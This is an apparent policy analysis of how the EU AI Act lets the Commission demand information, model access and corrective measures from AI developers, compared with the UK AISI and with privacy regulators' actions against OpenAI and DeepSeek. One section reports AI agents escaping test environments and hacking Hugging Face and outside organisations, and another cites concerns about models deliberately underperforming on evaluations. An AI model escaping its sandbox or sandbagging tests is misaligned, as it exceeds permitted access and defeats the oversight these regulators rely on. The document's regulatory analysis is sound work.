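The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's working test is whether the model can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The duties fall on the model's "provider", the company that develops it (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name, regardless of where the company is headquartered or whether it charges for the model. If Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical American developers, sell subscriptions in France, both are providers, even without an office in the EU.

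Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and inform the AI Office. Officials therefore have a contact within the EU, but Article 101 provides for fines on the provider, not the representative. Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model carries "systemic risk".

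That label brings the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in a US control on model weights that the Trump administration later abandoned. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

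Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but most of today's frontier models are newer.

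The Act is least clear about unreleased models. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that any unreleased model is still in development.

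The Commission can reasonably argue that the Act's duties begin before a model's launch. The duty to notify can arise before training ends, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A duty to reduce systemic risks would also achieve little if it began only after launch. No court has ruled on this question. The Commission's position is weaker for a model that the developer never offers in the EU. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the model probably fell outside the Act.

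### Dialogue and requests for information

The Act allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about a model's tests and safeguards before requesting information, access or corrective measures, but never requires it to. In the spring 2026 consultation on the procedural rules, BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to make a dialogue compulsory before any demand for access. The Commission did not add this requirement to the final rules.

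A developer can decline a dialogue with the Commission without being fined. It may prefer to take part, because if it offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. An invitation to a dialogue also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine the company for the conduct under investigation.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act already requires the developer to write, or for any further information necessary to assess compliance, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 91*. It may also ask on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel justifies its request. The Commission does not need to suspect the developer of wrongdoing. This power covers many of the documents that AISI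 gets only when a company chooses to share them, such as accounts of training and test results.

A Commission request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The developer's lawyers can answer, but the developer remains responsible for mistakes. It can be fined for refusing or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In competition cases, EU judges have held that a company must hand over documents and facts but need not admit an infringement, and a developer could probably rely on the same rule.

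Mondaq also describes a weaker, "simple" request that the AI Office can send about AI systems, meaning products built on models. A company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for answering it falsely. Article 91 does not distinguish between weaker and stronger requests about models, yet the first requests to model developers, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

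### Orders for access to a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself on two grounds, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. For a model with systemic risk, it can also investigate the risk without first asking for documents, particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert. The Commission may demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and must give its reasons and a deadline.

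The Act left the meaning of "further appropriate technical means" open. The Commission settled it in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July after publishing a draft on 12 March. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 2, the Commission may order any of the following:

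- access through an API, or internal access of the kind the developer's own staff have
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with the model.

The list isn't exhaustive, but it covers nearly every level of access that testers now obtain by negotiation. The Commission must specify the means, tools and conditions in a decision, and may set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't spoil the test. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

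Access to model weights was the most disputed part of the draft. BSA objected that regulators would be demanding copies of files they expect developers to keep secure. It pointed out that the code of practice lets companies give outside evaluators API access, testing on their premises or secure hardware instead of weights, and argued that the AI Office could work the same way. It also warned that governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law would cite the EU's example to justify similar demands.

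Uuk (2026) defended access to the weights in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its method could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Inspecting the model's internal activity gives testers another way to look for this.

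The code is a weak guide here because it covers evaluators whom a developer brings in to meet its own duties. A regulator investigating that developer has more reason to distrust the conditions the developer sets. The worry about imitation by other governments is harder to answer, since a developer that has given its weights to one government will find it more awkward to tell the next that this is impossible. The Commission kept weights on the list, but it can still choose something less intrusive in a given case, such as working on the developer's servers.

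CCIA Europe (2026), another industry association, complained that the draft allowed unlimited access and asked for a clear preference for APIs. Both associations wanted the Commission to drop its claim to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission kept it and, if anything, widened it, since the final text says access includes "but [is] not limited to" those levels. It also kept the power to change a system's state, although BSA wanted to allow only inspection. But it added that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Developers could argue in court that access fails this requirement, but it is looser than the strict necessity test CCIA Europe wanted.

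The draft let the Commission order a developer to "disable and remove" any logging that could record the Commission's access, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The industry groups replied that companies use logs to detect theft, that the Act itself requires good cybersecurity, and that without logs a developer could not check what the evaluators had done. Uuk supported the power because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. The final text drops "and remove" and allows the order only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. BSA proposed that both sides agree on a logging method in advance. This would have met both concerns better, and the final text does not prevent the Commission from doing it.

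The Commission also left practical gaps. BSA observed that many models run on cloud servers that the developer does not own and may have no right to open to officials. For an open-weight model, thousands of people unconnected to the developer may be running copies. The final text still refers to "the infrastructure used for hosting" without specifying whose. Uuk asked for an express right to test versions without safeguards, like the "helpful-only" models that developers lend to AISI. The final text doesn't mention these versions, although safeguards that hid a model's abilities could easily count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation. He also wanted longer evaluations for riskier models, but the Commission still decides the length of each test case by case.

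The AI Act's rules on models include no power to search a company's offices, as competition officials can, so the Commission needs the developer to open the account or copy the file. Refusing is an infringement, for which the Commission can fine the developer. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that the draft offered no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to PPC Land, and the Commission did not add one.

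### Outside experts and the protection of secrets

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It normally chooses them through a public call for expressions of interest and can keep a standing list of candidates. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. CCIA Europe objected to using the panel because those who raise an alert about a model might then test it, but the Commission kept the option.

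Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, has evaluated models for it before, or has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies the expert. Uuk had asked for stricter limits. He noted that the European Medicines Agency looks back three years for jobs in industry, and the European Food Safety Authority looks back five years for a wider range of interests. He conceded that few people know how to test frontier models, and proposed letting former employees of developers serve without restriction until August 2028. The Commission adopted his requests for a declaration of interests and for a power to end an appointment.

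Developers gained a limited say as well. The draft gave them no way to challenge an expert, and CCIA Europe asked for one. Under the final Article 3, a developer may submit reasoned concerns, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert is unqualified or not independent. This standard is so high that it will probably catch only blatant cases. (The article also cites the wrong paragraph when it refers to these concerns, which a careful lawyer may one day exploit.)

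Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and experts to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They must request only data that is strictly necessary, secure it properly and delete it when they no longer need it. Exceptions apply, for instance, where a criminal case or enforcement of the Act requires disclosure. Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. AISI would have difficulty using this route because it is not a regulator.

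EU staff also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave, and the new regulation extends this duty to outside experts. CCIA Europe said the draft ignored Article 78's security requirements, and the final text expressly applies them to experts. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to appoint only experts with proven security measures. The Commission must now assess an expert's security arrangements, but the text does not expressly bar it from appointing someone whose arrangements are poor.

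A developer's secrets can also leak to its rivals during a case. A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may come from competitors or customers. The company gets only redacted copies. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, may read the redacted parts but must keep them confidential. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

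If the Commission decides that it may disclose information a company calls secret, the company has one week to object, and the Commission can then overrule the objection with a reasoned decision. CCIA Europe thought a week was too short for a large file. The Commission kept that limit but can extend deadlines on request. Uuk criticised the rules because they don't require the Commission to publish even a summary of an evaluation. The public might therefore learn less from compulsory European tests than from AISI's voluntary ones.

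### Corrective measures

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can "request" from a developer. The Commission can require the developer to take steps to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

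The Commission cannot use the second measure without an evaluation, which is why the power to test matters. The third has no condition of its own beyond being "necessary and appropriate". A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off access for European customers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model.

Before imposing a measure, the Commission must normally give its reasons and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, except in an emergency. For emergencies, Article 5 of the new regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and an apparent breach of the Act. These can include keeping a model off the market.

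CCIA Europe argued that this was unlawful because the Act and the EU's general product safety rules allow such orders for AI systems but not for models, and an implementing regulation can't create a power that the Act does not contain. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so an interim order only does so sooner. The objection is serious enough that a developer would probably raise it in court. CCIA Europe also asked for a right to be heard before such an order, which the final article does not mention. Uuk wanted the power to continue after proceedings open, but the Commission did not agree.

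### Fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, fails to answer a request for information or gives a false answer, refuses access to a model, or ignores a corrective measure. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose Birch had a turnover of €200 million last year and Alder €40 billion. Three per cent of Birch's turnover is €6 million, so the €15 million maximum applies, and a fine could reach 7.5% of its turnover. Alder's maximum is 3% of its turnover, or €1.2 billion. The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. In setting the actual fine, the Commission must take account of how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what would be proportionate. If the provider is part of a larger group, the Commission may want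 to count the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases, though Article 101 mentions only the provider's.

The maximum fine is the same for refusing a test as for breaking the Act's safety duties, so a developer that has broken those duties cannot lower its maximum fine by keeping officials out. But a rich developer might still prefer a fine to handing over its weights. Other digital laws let the EU add a penalty for each day a company fails to comply. The new regulation mentions such periodic payments in its rules on time limits, but neither it nor the Act explains when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. Uuk pointed out this gap in April, and it remains in the final text. The Commission's best threat against a developer that kept refusing may therefore be to restrict its model's sale.

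To impose a fine, the Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has 21 days to reply, which the Commission can extend. The draft rules had set a minimum of 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The reply is limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases, but the Commission added neither.

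The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The draft let the Commission reopen a closed case "at any time". The Commission removed those words but can still reopen a case, for example if the company misled it or the model has become more dangerous. A fined company can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Courts in EU countries can enforce the fine against assets there, but an American court would not help collect it.

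### What AISI can only ask for

The AI Office and AISI want many of the same things from developers. The difference lies in what happens when a developer refuses.

| Matter | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and answers | Can require them by a deadline | Can ask, and the developer chooses what to share |
| Access to the model | Can order API access, source code, weights or hosting infrastructure | Gets whatever access the developer agrees to |
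| Logs of the tests | Can order the developer to switch logging off | Can ask the developer not to log its prompts |
| Outside experts | Appoints them, and the developer may comment | Can hire them, but the developer may refuse to work with them |
| Repairing a flaw | Can require it after an evaluation | Can recommend it |
| Stopping sales | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Can warn the developer or ministers |
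| Refusal | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No penalty |

In practice AISI has often had better access, because developers voluntarily give it models before release. Before August 2026 the Commission also had to rely on voluntary access, with less success. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, though OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. The Commission can now order access to a model on the EU market, but it would probably have to wait until the model launches, while AISI might get access earlier.

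The EU AI Office can order access to the weights of Google's Gemini because Google sells the model in the EU. AISI can rely only on Google's non-binding memorandum, even though Google DeepMind builds Gemini partly in London, where AISI has its headquarters.

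## First uses and limits of the EU's powers

The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because MLex reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote on the weekend of 29 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions the post and the Commission's confirmation on 1 September. The Commission does not seem to have published the date it sent the requests.

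Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure the models, use outside evaluators and monitor the models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks, asking for the summary and an account of how they follow copyright law. Other reports give 30 as the total for all the requests, and the Commission named no recipients, so it is unclear how many developers got the safety questions. Some recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the AI Office did not write to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue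 with some of them.

The title "Simple request for information" leaves some doubt about whether the Commission can fine a company for not answering. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, and the Commission can fine it for silence only after demanding the information in a formal decision. The AI Act's article on fines makes no such distinction for models. Mondaq accordingly calls the requests legally binding, and The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin as saying that refusing one is "finable on its own". A company that stayed silent could still contest a fine by citing the title and the fact that the Act requires the Commission to warn about fines for wrong or incomplete answers, but not for silence. The Commission would probably repeat the demand in a firmer form before risking a court case. It has not needed to, since Virkkunen has said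 that the companies replied.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. Both companies briefed the Commission before its powers took effect, according to The Financial Express.

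The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss these incidents. Press reports that day, including cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, said OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin relied on Euronews for this and had not verified its report.

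"Investigating" seems too strong a word for what the AI Office had done by then. The topics Virkkunen listed in October were the general ones from August, and the AI Office did not send specific questions about the incidents until 6 November. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said a formal investigation could still follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

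She also explained that the AI Office had to ask because, although both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Companies can report only what they notice, so the AI Office may eventually need the agents' logs, which it can demand in the same way as other documents.

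By early December nobody had reported an evaluation, a formal proceeding or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. The next enforcement step concerned products. On 2 December an EU ban on apps that generate fake nude images took effect, and the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about such apps under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

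### Testing, internal use and American-only release

The incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act "prior to" a model's release on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

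That rule is hard to find in the text. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI supplied nothing to anyone when its agents broke into a server. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, which defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape from a supposedly closed test doesn't fit that definition well.

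The Commission has a much better argument if the models involved were already on sale in Europe. Article 2(8) excludes only testing before release, and the duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents continue for as long as the model is on the market. This may be one reason the AI Office asked which models had caused the incidents.

A company can also use a model for its own work without selling it. Alder, the hypothetical American developer, might let its engineers write code with a model that no customer can buy. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such internal use, and sets out the arguments on each side.

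The arguments for coverage start from Article 2(1), which applies the Act to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, including for their own use, to EU-based users of AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that is used in the EU. If Alder's engineers in Dublin used the internal tool, all three might apply. But these provisions concern AI systems, and for general-purpose models Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, helps to extend coverage to models by treating a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes, but only where the model has no systemic risk, so Alder could not use the exemption for a frontier model.

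Alder could answer that a recital helps judges interpret the articles but cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. It could also keep the tool away from its European staff, since the Act defines putting a system into service by reference to use in the EU. Or it could rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reads that exemption narrowly, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. EU chemicals law draws a similar line, limiting scientific research to small-scale controlled experiments. On this reading, a model that helps build Alder's next commercial model is not exempt. Apollo Research concedes that the Commission might define scientific research broadly enough to include very large projects.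 The paper also contrasts the Act with California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

The EU's case is strongest when staff in the EU use the model and weakest when only people in California do. Most frontier developers could easily limit access to staff outside the EU.

A model released only in the United States raises a similar problem. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that Europeans cannot use but that somebody uses to hack European computers. The provision on output used in the EU might apply, but like much of Article 2(1) it covers AI systems rather than models. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably also have relied on the exclusion for research and testing when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners.

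The Commission might do better with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September to American organisations only. The Act regulates models, and Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which is generally available. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to Europeans, the Commission could argue that the shared model is on the EU market and demand access to it without the filters that European customers get. Anthropic would reply that the two versions are separate models. The Commission's guidelines support its argument because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, but they do not bind judges.

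### The talks over Mythos Preview

The EU had no enforceable powers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that April and gave it to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder. AISI also had access. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the AI Office did not, although it had been holding regular technical meetings with Anthropic under the code of practice since August 2025.

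In May, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether it had requested access to Mythos in its four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model. He avoided the question, so the Commission may only have hinted that it wanted access. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access.

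OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model specialised in computer security, to European governments and businesses as well as the AI Office, as part of a plan that included security briefings. Regnier welcomed the offer but could not yet say which EU body would use the model, and he gave no details of how the Commission would protect it. By then AISI had spent more than two years building a testing team, so a developer worried about leaks had a practical reason to prefer AISI, regardless of the developer's view of the EU's law.

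At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. The AI Office would not gain its powers for another two months, and Anthropic may have wanted to offer access before officials could demand it. It may equally have been responding to the political complaints, or have been ready to admit more partners.

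Had the powers applied in April, they would probably have helped less than Virkkunen suggested in June, when she said that access to models would "become mandatory" from August. The Act requires an assessment before AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing go on the market, but Tech Policy Press points out that it requires nothing similar for general-purpose models, even those with systemic risk. Anthropic could have answered an order for access by saying that Mythos Preview was not on the EU market. The Commission would then have had to defend one of the contested readings in court while AISI was already publishing its results.

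### What a company can do instead of complying

A developer that dislikes the EU's terms can keep its product out of the EU. Companies had done this under other laws before the AI Act's duties for models applied. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months later than in Britain and the United States, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that handles images, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its new AI features on European iPhones, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

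A developer that withholds a mass-market product from the EU loses a large market and leaves its customers to rivals. It loses very little by withholding a model like Mythos Preview, which only about 50 organisations could use anyway. The Commission's threat to restrict sales has no force against a company that isn't selling in the EU. The Commission therefore has the least leverage over the models with the most dangerous abilities, when their developers are most cautious about releasing them. Europeans also remain vulnerable to anyone elsewhere who uses such a model against them.

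A developer that delays its EU release gets the same protection for a shorter time. A company could release a model in the United States, fix the worst faults and release it in the EU a few months later. European users would benefit, but the AI Office would still see the model too late to influence the first release.

A company can also challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court, but this does not automatically suspend the decision. To have it suspended, the company has to persuade a judge that waiting for the ruling would cause it serious and irreparable harm. An order to hand over model weights would be a good case for suspension, because the company could not take back a copied file. An order for API access would be much harder to suspend. A company that received only a "simple" request might struggle to challenge it, since EU courts review acts that have binding legal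 effects and the Commission could say that the request had none. That argument would make it difficult for the Commission to fine the company for not responding.

A developer that refuses to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, has the same duties but loses the code's agreed method of showing compliance. A company that avoids informal talks may also receive formal requests sooner, since Mondaq reports that the AI Office chose the recipients of its copyright questions partly because they had avoided such talks. But signing the code did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic from formal requests. The US government's opposition to European rules gives American companies another reason to resist.

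### What binding power has added

The Commission has used its powers to get written answers from developers on three continents, including some that had ignored its informal approaches. AISI cannot make a company reply. The Commission can also punish a false answer, so its officials have more reason to trust the answers they get. These powers are valuable for questions about training data, security and past incidents, where the company holds the facts.

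The EU's powers have not yet led to any known access to a model. In the same months, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release with no legal power to require access, and nobody has reported that the AI Office also tested it before release. The European Commission calls technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough, so it may not have wanted to order access so early.

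Four months is also short by the Commission's standards. It has supervised large platforms under the Digital Services Act since April 2023 and opened more than a dozen proceedings, but by December 2026 it had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It took two years to fine one of them, Elon Musk's X. At that pace, a case against an AI developer that began early in 2027 would end in 2029, when the model would be long out of date.

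A shortage of staff could slow the Commission further. Agence Europe reported that in June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety and had to supervise every developer of advanced models that sells in the EU. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and can choose which models to test.

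## Privacy, competition and online safety regulators as a substitute

A government without an AI law still has regulators that can demand information from foreign developers. Large language models learn from text full of personal data, and privacy regulators oversee how companies use it. Competition authorities investigate the largest technology companies, and in Britain Ofcom supervises social networks and search engines, some of which now contain chatbots. Britain's competition authority and Ofcom can also order a company to run a test. Ministers who want to know what a model can do might therefore try to use these regulators in place of the legal power that AISI lacks.

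### What a privacy regulator can order

Under the EU's GDPR, a national data protection authority can order a company to supply any information the authority needs for its work, audit how the company handles personal data, and enter its premises. Its strongest power is to limit or ban "processing", a term that covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting it and training a model on it. Britain's version of the law gives the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) much the same powers, and the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring one of its notices. These laws expressly cover some companies with no local office, as the Clearview litigation showed.

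A chatbot company cannot answer users without processing what they type, so a ban on processing Italians' data amounts to a ban on serving Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to use this power against a major AI developer.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later admitted that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry on its own initiative. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which ended the inquiry, the regulator soon suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not told people it was doing so, and made no attempt to check users' ages.

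On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to explain itself. It blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

In April the authority set nine conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use whether or not they had accounts, and let them correct or erase false statements that ChatGPT made about them. It could no longer use its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and had to rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", a ground that requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set a deadline of 30 April for most of the conditions, with later deadlines for checking ages and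 for an information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI met the April deadline, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to ANSA (2023). OpenAI could not yet correct false statements, but offered to consider requests sent by email or through a form. The order required it to agree the content of its campaign with the authority first, but it ran newspaper advertisements and an interview with an executive without doing so.

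In reply to the first of the Garante's two requests for information, OpenAI described three sources of training data: public web pages, material licensed from other companies, and text from users and paid trainers. It said it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data and used software to strip some personal details during later training. It also enclosed its data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people whose data the company uses. The first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT launched, although the GDPR requires the assessment before processing starts.

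OpenAI told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, more about training than AISI reportedly learns from any developer. But it described its data sources only in general terms. Its answers concerned privacy, and the Garante did not ask whether GPT-4 could help someone build a weapon.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024. The Garante sent Ireland only the matters that were continuing, and argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. According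 to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court rejected this argument and found that any case still undecided when the establishment appeared should have moved to Ireland.

The law firm expects Ireland to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary from a research group on AI regulation, doubts that Ireland can, because its authority comes from the company's Irish establishment, which did not exist until after the conduct at issue had ended. If that is right, a company could escape punishment for a launch by opening a European office before any regulator reached a decision. The GDPR question may have to go to the EU's Court of Justice. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the ruling removed the only enforcement decision that Europe's response to ChatGPT had produced.

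The ruling matters less for emergency orders. The GDPR lets any national authority take urgent measures in its own territory for up to three months, even if another authority leads the case. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* reports that the court found no urgency to justify the 2024 decision, which came more than a year and a half after the bug. An order like the 2023 block, issued ten days after the bug, would be much more likely to qualify for the exception. The block also achieved more than the fine, since it led OpenAI to change the product within a month.

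### DeepSeek in Italy and Korea

The Garante's powers worked on OpenAI partly because OpenAI accepted that it had to answer, which DeepSeek did not. In January 2025, when the Chinese company's chatbot had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world, the Garante gave it 20 days to say what personal data it collected, where it got the data, and whether it stored the data in China. The two companies behind DeepSeek replied within about two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer "completely insufficient" and immediately banned them from processing Italians' data.

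The GDPR covers a foreign company that offers a service to people in the EU, even free of charge, so DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. But the Garante could not collect a fine from a company with no office or staff in Italy, and it learned nothing about the model. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores by then. Italians could evidently still use the service, because in June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly that the chatbot could invent facts. This time DeepSeek engaged with the regulator, which closed the case after the company promised clearer warnings.

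DeepSeek also cooperated in South Korea. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and in mid-February suspended new downloads of its app there, though existing users could keep using it. The commission's staff examined the app's traffic themselves and found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent.

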